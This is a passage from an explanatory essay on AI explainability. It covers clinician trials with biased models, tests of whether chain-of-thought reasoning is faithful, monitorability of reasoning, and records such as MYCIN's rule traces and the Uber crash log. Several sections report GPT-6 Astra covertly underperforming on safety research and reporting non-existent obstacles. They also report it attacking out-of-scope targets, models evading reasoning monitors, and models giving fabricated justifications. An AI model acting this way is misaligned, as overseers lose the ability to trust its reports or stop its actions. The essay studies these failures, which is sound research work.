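Someone has to check such a guarantee, though, and it may cover more cases than anyone could test. For a gradient explanation, the lender could prove it by using a model built so that its slope cannot change faster than a known rate. Accepting this restriction would move the lender some way towards Rudin's position. The model might lose little accuracy, since Günther and colleagues point to image classifiers that are accurate despite their low curvature. Nobody has yet worked out how tight the limits must be for the explanations to be useful in practice, and not only informative in the mathematical sense. Until providers supply guarantees of some kind, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that these methods are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

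### Clinicians and a biased model

The theorems do not cover how people use explanations. A clinician might fail to use an informative explanation, or make good use of one that guarantees nothing, and only experiments can show which happens.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, a randomised trial of whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive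 pulmonary disease was present.

The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians diagnosed the first two patients without help, which gave a baseline. They saw an AI model's predictions for the next six and advice from a hypothetical colleague for the last. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray marking the areas that had influenced the model.

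Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the predictions changed that figure.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the damage from the biased predictions came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. With the heatmaps, clinicians recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost.

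This result is discouraging because the researchers meant the fault to be obvious. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that a heatmap might highlight areas of low bone density in a patient over 80, which has no bearing on pneumonia. Jabbour had expected participants to see this and disregard the prediction. But a heatmap shows only where the model found something, so a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from age. The students who looked at LIME's wolves and huskies only had to recognise snow, and the experimenters had asked them to judge the classifier, not to diagnose a patient.

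*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses the 9.1-point fall in accuracy to argue that explanations can be counterproductive and that developers should rely on verification instead. The trial doesn't show that explanations are counterproductive. Accuracy fell further when clinicians saw the biased predictions without heatmaps, so the heatmaps gave little protection but did no visible harm. The trial was also a web survey, its participants were younger than the average clinician, and it tested only one kind of explanation. Clinicians might have noticed the bias more easily if they had been told that the model would have put the risk of pneumonia far lower for a patient of 60.

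### Results from other experiments

Other experiments have had mixed results. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations. They cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a visual explanation than with the black box alone. The radiologists became more likely both to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as the Michigan researchers had hoped. They also cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output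 would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, much as scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, post-hoc explanations can help with prediction even if they are unreliable for finding faults.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed, about 16%. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

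What a trial can show about explanations depends heavily on whether it includes wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. In such a trial, anything that makes people agree with the model will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that would persuade them just as well when the model was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews the clinical evidence and concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

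Persuasion might also explain why two findings about expertise seem to conflict. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which the least experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both findings would make sense if explanations mainly lead less expert people to follow the model more often, because they would then do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong.

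The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the patient's own image than when they were based on typical examples.

A recent trial found a larger effect for explanations that a language model wrote itself, which are therefore model-produced and not post-hoc. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, and gave some of them advice from GPT-4, first released in 2023. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little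 or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy over working without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures give only weak support for this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time in the step-by-step group, 30.6% in the group with little or no explanation, and 80.0% in the group given the list of five. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The step-by-step group's advantage over the group given the diagnosis alone remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every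 format, although that also removed the cases in which its help made the most difference. The trial is reasonable evidence that radiologists do better with step-by-step advice, but not that they catch more of the model's mistakes.

### Tested reliability instead of explanation

If explanations so often fail to help clinicians find errors, a hospital might do better to put the effort into testing. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. *"Just" accuracy?*, which argues against this view, quotes his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". Doctors cannot always say how a treatment works, but they prescribe it if there is good evidence that it does. London thinks a diagnostic model should meet the same standard.

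The Michigan trial and a small experiment give this view some support. In the trial, measuring the biased model's accuracy separately for patients over 80 would have revealed the fault before any clinician saw a heatmap, and Jabbour recommends careful validation before hospitals deploy a model. In the experiment, reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 people used two disease-screening tools, one trained on balanced data and the other on data in which some outcomes were much rarer than others. With the balanced tool, they could tell correct advice from incorrect advice better than chance. The paper suggests that the balance of the training data may affect people's behaviour more than explanations do, though it doesn't recommend abandoning explanations.

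Testing, however, finds only the faults that someone thought to test for, and only when the test data resemble real use. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed an ordinary test, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have spotted the danger. Explanations and tests therefore complement each other more than London's argument implies, at least for developers, who can use an explanation to decide what to test next.

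His critics also object on behalf of the people whom decisions affect. Some who share his view have called the preference for interpretable systems over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", and *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires an explanation when a hospital uses AI to allocate scarce treatment. This seems right, and it applies to loans as well. The analogy with drugs works for a patient who wants to get better and has no reason to dispute how the drug works, but it works less well for someone who has lost out to other people under a rule and wants to know whether the rule was applied to the right facts. Our lender might prove that its model is right about 95% of applicants, but our applicant could still be one of the other 5%. Unless the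 applicant learned that the refusal depended on the record of the default, they would have no reason to check it.

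## Whether a model's own account matches how it reached its answer

The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations could not tell from the text whether those steps had produced the diagnosis, because a false account can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers therefore deliberately introduce something that influences a model's answer, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions that influence.

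### Planting a hint

Suppose a lender's language model reads an application and recommends acceptance. An experimenter adds one line to the file, "The branch manager thinks we should refuse", and runs the model again, and it recommends refusal. If the software always picks the most probable token, the added line must have caused the change, because chance plays no part. If the model's stated reasoning includes only the applicant's default, it omits the line that changed the recommendation.

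Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, run this test on multiple-choice questions in four steps.

1. The model writes its reasoning and picks an option.
2. The experimenter chooses one of the other options at random and adds a hint in its favour, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. The model reasons and answers again. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which it has switched to the hinted option.
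4. A second language model reads the new reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint. Searching for the word "professor" would not be enough, because a model may refer to the professor only in a closing check that had no effect on its answer.

The score is a simple fraction:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option in which the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

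Zaman and Srivastava's judging model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

The test goes back to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with solved examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still argued for that answer in detail.

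In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another of their experiments, in which they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead of recording that they had followed the hint.

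These percentages cover only the questions on which a hint changed the answer. They do not mean that three-quarters of everything Claude wrote was misleading, because many questions may contain no hidden influence for the model to leave out. But a loan officer reading one page of reasoning cannot tell whether a hidden influence affected the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

A hint test can detect only when a model leaves out something an experimenter planted. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, their maps of a model's internal steps, to find an unplanted mismatch between a model's account and how it reached its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95.

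In the graph, two calculations ran side by side. One used features that work like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and produced a rough total in the nineties. The other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5, which narrows the total to 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5. This method is correct, but the graph showed a different one.

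Barez and colleagues classify the model's account as incomplete because it left out the lookup features. That seems too generous, because the model also described carrying a 1, which Lindsey and colleagues did not find it doing. The account was therefore unfaithful as well as incomplete. A likely reason is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and learned to do addition separately, by being trained to produce correct sums.

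The model wrote this account after its answer, so it could not have contributed to the result. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a mismatch in reasoning that came before an answer. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it needed that value to reach 4.

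Claude's misdescription of its addition harmed nobody, since both methods give 95. The results could be more serious if a lender's model described the accepted method of weighing income against debts when it had relied on the applicant's postcode.

### Four requirements for a faithful account

Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. In the earlier example, a model writes that a default is fifteen months old and therefore too old to count as recent.

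- **Causal relevance:** every step must matter. If somebody changes "fifteen months" to "five months" and the decision stays the same, that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the decision must follow from the reasoning. A correct argument about dates fails this requirement if the model was really following the branch manager's note.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning must include every factor that was critical to the decision. It fails if the applicant's high income also had to be there for the model to accept.
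- **Soundness:** the reasoning must meet the proper standards for the task, such as logic or the law. A model that miscounted the months would fail.

Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account that leaves out some internal calculations, as long as it names the important causes and correctly describes how they combined. They call all four of their requirements necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model may reason badly. The second statement seems right, since a faithful account of bad reasoning should include the mistake.

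They also sort the known failures by how useful the text still is. In one, called silent correction, a model makes a mistake in its written steps and fixes it without saying so. For example, when asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, a model may write that the third side is 16, which would give a total of 33, but then add 13 instead and reach the correct answer of 30.

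| Failure | How to detect it | What the text is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| The model argues for an answer that a hint or bias chose | Change the prompt and run the model again | Nothing as an explanation, because it describes the wrong process |
| The model corrects an error without saying so | Read the steps closely for contradictions | Something, because the answer is right even though the route may be wrong |
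| The model uses a shortcut that it does not mention | Examine the model's internal calculation | A good deal if somebody checks it, because it has lost detail but is not false |

An outsider can detect the most harmful failure on this ranking without access to the model's parameters, but has to guess which influence to test. Nobody would think to remove the manager's note from a file without knowing that such notes affect the model.

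Barez and colleagues also measured how much researchers rely on written reasoning. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o graded each paper's claims on a five-level scale, based on extracts. In 18.6% of the papers, the main method treated the reasoning as an account of the model's internal computation, for example by reading it to diagnose errors. Another 3.1% relied on it for safety, for example to detect deception. The central claims of these papers, 21.7% of the total, depend on the reasoning being faithful.

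The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The first two results fit the claim by Barez and colleagues that reliance is notably higher in high-stakes fields. The share in law and finance, 23%, is about the same as the overall figure, but three papers are too few to support any conclusion. The survey measures what researchers assume about written reasoning, and another language model did the grading, so it cannot show how often the reasoning in these papers was wrong.

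### Whether an omission makes the account false

Zaman and Srivastava accept the results of hint tests but dispute what those results mean. A model's calculation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any account of it in ordinary sentences must leave things out. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete, which they distinguish from being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness to include completeness, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The rest is about what other role the reasoning played when it left the hint out.

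Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models, two from the Llama family and one Gemma, on questions that take several steps to answer. The hint was either a professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, or a pattern of black squares that marked the right option in solved examples and the hinted option in the question itself. The ordinary hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful for every combination of model, question set and hint, and nearly all of it when the hint was the metadata label or the black squares.

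They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed. The first, called Filler Tokens, replaces the whole text with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the text counts as faithful because it was contributing to the answer. In many settings more than 20% of the failed texts passed, and 60% did for the smaller Llama model with black squares.

The other test, Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning Steps, changes the model rather than the text. The experimenter trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. The model then answers without writing out any reasoning. If its answer has changed, the forgotten step reflected something in the parameters that the model had been using. The test works only when the model originally gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.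 For the smaller Llama model, at least half of the texts the test could assess passed, and the results for the larger one were mostly similar. Gemma tended to do better on the three-dots test and worse on the unlearning test, which suggests that no single test captures faithfulness.

These results are good evidence that the reasoning often affected the answer. But both tests are lenient. In the unlearning test, a text passes if any one of its steps mattered, however misleading the others are. Replacing a text with dots shows whether it contributed to the answer, but a text can contribute while concealing the reason for that answer. Suppose the branch manager's note leads the lender's model to write three paragraphs on how unreliable people with defaults are, and the model then refuses the loan because of those paragraphs. If they were replaced with dots, the model might approve the loan.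 Filler Tokens would then count the paragraphs as faithful, even though they don't tell the applicant that the manager intervened.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested directly for this route from hint to text to answer. Causal mediation analysis, in its standard form, separates the effect that a cause has through an intermediate step from the effect it has by other routes. Here, the experimenter takes the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint and gives it to the model along with the original question, which has no hint. The effect that passes through the text is

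$$P(\text{hinted answer}\mid x,c_h)-P(\text{hinted answer}\mid x,c)$$

where *x* is the question without the hint, *c* is the reasoning the model wrote for it, and *c<sub>h</sub>* is the reasoning it wrote with the hint. If the difference is above zero, the hint has influenced the answer through the text, because the model can no longer see the hint itself. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints carried part of their influence this way even when the text did not mention them.

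So a model can reach the hinted answer by reasoning, rather than by copying it and justifying it afterwards. This should reassure a developer who wants to know whether written reasoning affects a model's answers. It helps an applicant who wants to contest a refusal much less, because the written reasoning omits the one fact they could challenge. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. For high-stakes decisions, Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument. Both sides recommend checking written reasoning against other evidence.

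### Why the professor gets mentioned and the black squares do not

If a model leaves out a hint merely to save space, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. Zaman and Srivastava therefore had each model answer each question 128 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They adapted a measure from tests of computer programming and called it faithful@k:

$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

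For each question, *n* is the number of attempts in which the model switched to the hinted option, and *c* is the number of those that mention the hint. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all omit the hint. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one mentions the hint, and 𝔼 averages the result over all questions.

For the professor's opinion, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the two Llama models improved more slowly and stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference to any model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness about the professor is incompleteness. They hypothesize that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, perhaps because of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what people seem to want. Their results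 would also fit a simpler hypothesis, that an expert's opinion is easier for models to put into words than a pattern of squares.

A figure of 0.9 is compatible with a low rate of disclosure in any single attempt. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would mention him about 89% of the time. A loan applicant usually gets one explanation, not 16. An auditor could run the model many times and look for any attempt that mentions an improper influence. The results for the professor suggest that this would sometimes work, but the results for the other hints suggest that it would miss the kind of influence a bank should worry about most, such as an odd code in an applicant's record that human reviewers would also miss.

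### Predicting what the model will do on a changed input

An explanation might be incomplete and still let people predict the model's behaviour. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, for practical purposes, reasoning has enough detail when an outside observer could reproduce the model's answer from it. They point out that it can meet this standard without mentioning a hint. For example, someone who reads three paragraphs against lending to people who have defaulted will correctly predict that the model refused the loan.

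Predicting what happens when the input changes is harder, and hint tests provide some evidence about it. Hint tests include only cases where the model's answer changes when the hint is removed. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, a reader has no grounds to expect that change. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a reader relying on the text alone could have predicted the effect of removing the hint in at most about a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cases. This is a hard test for the reader, because the experimenters chose a change that they knew would matter. Li and colleagues found that training greatly improved a model's own predictions about hints, but they tested what the model could report about itself when asked. People may learn much less from the reasoning it writes during an ordinary task.

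OpenAI found a less artificial example in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the company's account. Researchers noticed that on safety work Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. They then wrote matching pairs of coding tasks, describing one task in each pair as safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others.

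In most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. The reasoning usually included a brief ethical doubt at most. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might regard such tasks as dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. The researchers changed the task's label and found that the result changed, which someone reading the reasoning for one task would have had little reason to predict.

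### Catching a problem without a full account

Reviewers do not always need to know why a model acted; a security team may only need to know that something is wrong in time to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Even when a model's reasoning leaves out most of what influenced the model, a single sentence in it can still reveal a problem.

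AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated security exercises, with the safeguards that normally block attacks switched off, and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

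Those reasons may not be what caused the attacks, and the reasoning might well fail a hint test for faithfulness. But a monitor that reads "this is out of scope" just before an attack still has enough information to stop it. AISI cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation.

Written reasoning can also reveal a fault in the test. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better when they know someone is testing them.

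The reasoning offered a possible explanation. Depending on the model, 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts included a remark that this was probably an evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. The model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed the opposite, that it should resist malicious instructions planted in its input. A record of actions alone could not have separated these two groups. Hsu and Arnesen warn that they matched test cases with real ones only approximately and studied only six models. Because the models made their own guesses, something else about an attempt might also have affected both the guess and the result.

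### When reading the reasoning misleads the reviewer

In one of AISI's tests, a monitor caught fewer violations when it had more evidence. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of simulated security work in which the older GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full written reasoning.

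Exame traces the figures to OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks. The card gives neither the number of records in the comparison nor a reason for the monitor's worse performance. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that misled the monitor, or the two models may share blind spots, a risk AISI points out for models from the same family. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The percentages also leave out false alarms. A monitor that flagged every record would miss nothing but would be useless, so without the false-alarm rate it is impossible to tell whether the reasoning made the monitor worse overall or only less likely to flag records.

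Exame, however, mentions experiments presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which reading the reasoning helped to identify problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra card, where OpenAI says that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of written reasoning in some tests. Thezvi notes that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

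These findings are compatible. Reasoning helps a monitor when it contains an admission that the actions don't reveal, such as "this is out of scope", but does harm when it contains an innocent explanation for suspicious actions. A sensible precaution would be to have one monitor judge the actions alone and another judge the actions together with the reasoning, and to investigate if either raises an alarm. This would catch at least as many violations as looking at the actions alone, though it would produce more false alarms.

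Human reviewers probably have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to companies where AI agents write much of the software. When an agent submits code for review, it also describes what the code does and why. Reviewers read this description first and tend to accept it, which makes their review less independent. The researchers identified this hazard by studying how such companies work, not by experiment, but it fits the medical evidence that explanations can persuade people without improving their judgement. A loan officer who read the model's reasons before opening the file would face a similar hazard.

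### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Researchers measure monitorability by counting how many cases of misbehavior a monitor catches, so they need cases in which other evidence shows that the model misbehaved. Developers have begun to publish such measurements, and the recent ones are discouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of written reasoning compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the passage and the finding that Astra scored significantly lower than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

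Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in AISI's pre-release tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down intermediate results, which Korbak and colleagues argued it must do when a task is long enough. How long the task must be depends on the model, and AISI has tried to measure this with mathematics problems that models must answer without writing any steps.

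According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems any earlier model in the tests could solve would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a fraud or assessing a patient. Even so, most individual loan decisions would take a person far less than 40 minutes of reasoning, so a lender can't assume that a model like Astra had to write down whatever drove its decision.

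In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examined how several stages of building a model affect two indirect indicators of monitorability: how much the model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what that reasoning contains. The researchers call these indicators imperfect, but say that together they suggest more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

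Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that a model's ability to control its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive, and that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. AISI tested this ability only by giving models explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often it matters in ordinary use. These are reasons not to treat the two indicators as measurements of deception. They do little to weaken the case that reasoning will become less informative, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may leave out the important part unintentionally.

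Developers have some influence over how quickly this happens. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a more powerful model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. Safety methods may also conflict with each other. The Frontier Model Forum notes that process supervision, training a model on the quality of its individual reasoning steps, might make models safer but could also make their reasoning less useful to a monitor. It leaves open the possibility that developers should use the method anyway.

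## Whether a record of the run can show why something happened

An entry in our lender's log explains a refusal almost completely, because anyone can look up the other three rows of the table. Most systems are harder to understand, but people have tried to learn from their records. Examples include a medical program that listed the rules it had used, a test car that killed a pedestrian, and hundreds of AI agents that broke into another company's computers.

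### A medical program that cited its rules

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the organism causing an infection and choose a drug to treat it. The program reasoned from rules that the researchers had written with medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

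When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program cites a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces the rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third shows the purpose of the question, which is to apply a rule about patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids. If there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, that rule suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.2, among others.

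This trace was faithful because it listed the rules that had produced the result. A doctor could use it to check every step from the patient's data to the diagnosis.

While building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, Clancey discovered that the reasons behind the rules were missing. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Neither the rule nor the trace included the reason, which is that the drug collects in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. A doctor needs to know this reason to judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

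The trace also left out why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order, so deliberate sequences looked the same as accidental ones. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which they had been entered, so a question about alcoholism could come before one about steroids for no medical reason. But the order within a rule could be deliberate. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey explains that a rule put a patient's age before alcoholism to express that young children are unlikely to be alcoholics.

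Even the certainty numbers were ambiguous. They combined the strength of the evidence for a diagnosis with the importance of considering that diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a doctor who saw 0.4 could not tell how much of it reflected probability.

Clancey found that doctors, when asked, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or produced reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had taken. By 1993 he had stopped thinking of a rule's justification as objective proof, because people could construct any number of arguments for or against the rule. He suggested recording what had been wrong with the previous version of the model when people used it. Our lender could keep a note like this about its threshold of 0.50, but somebody would have to write it when the lender chose the threshold, because no run would generate it.

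### The last six seconds before the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted where the object would go, and planned the car's steering and braking. The software recorded the results of these stages, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, used the records to produce a timeline.

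| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
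| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Can no longer steer around her, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the failure came in the later stages. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual behaviour of its class, such as following a lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the past positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane.

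By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her during that second. Afterwards it did not brake hard, because Uber had not designed it to do so when braking would only make a collision less severe.

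The records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera inside the car had filmed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

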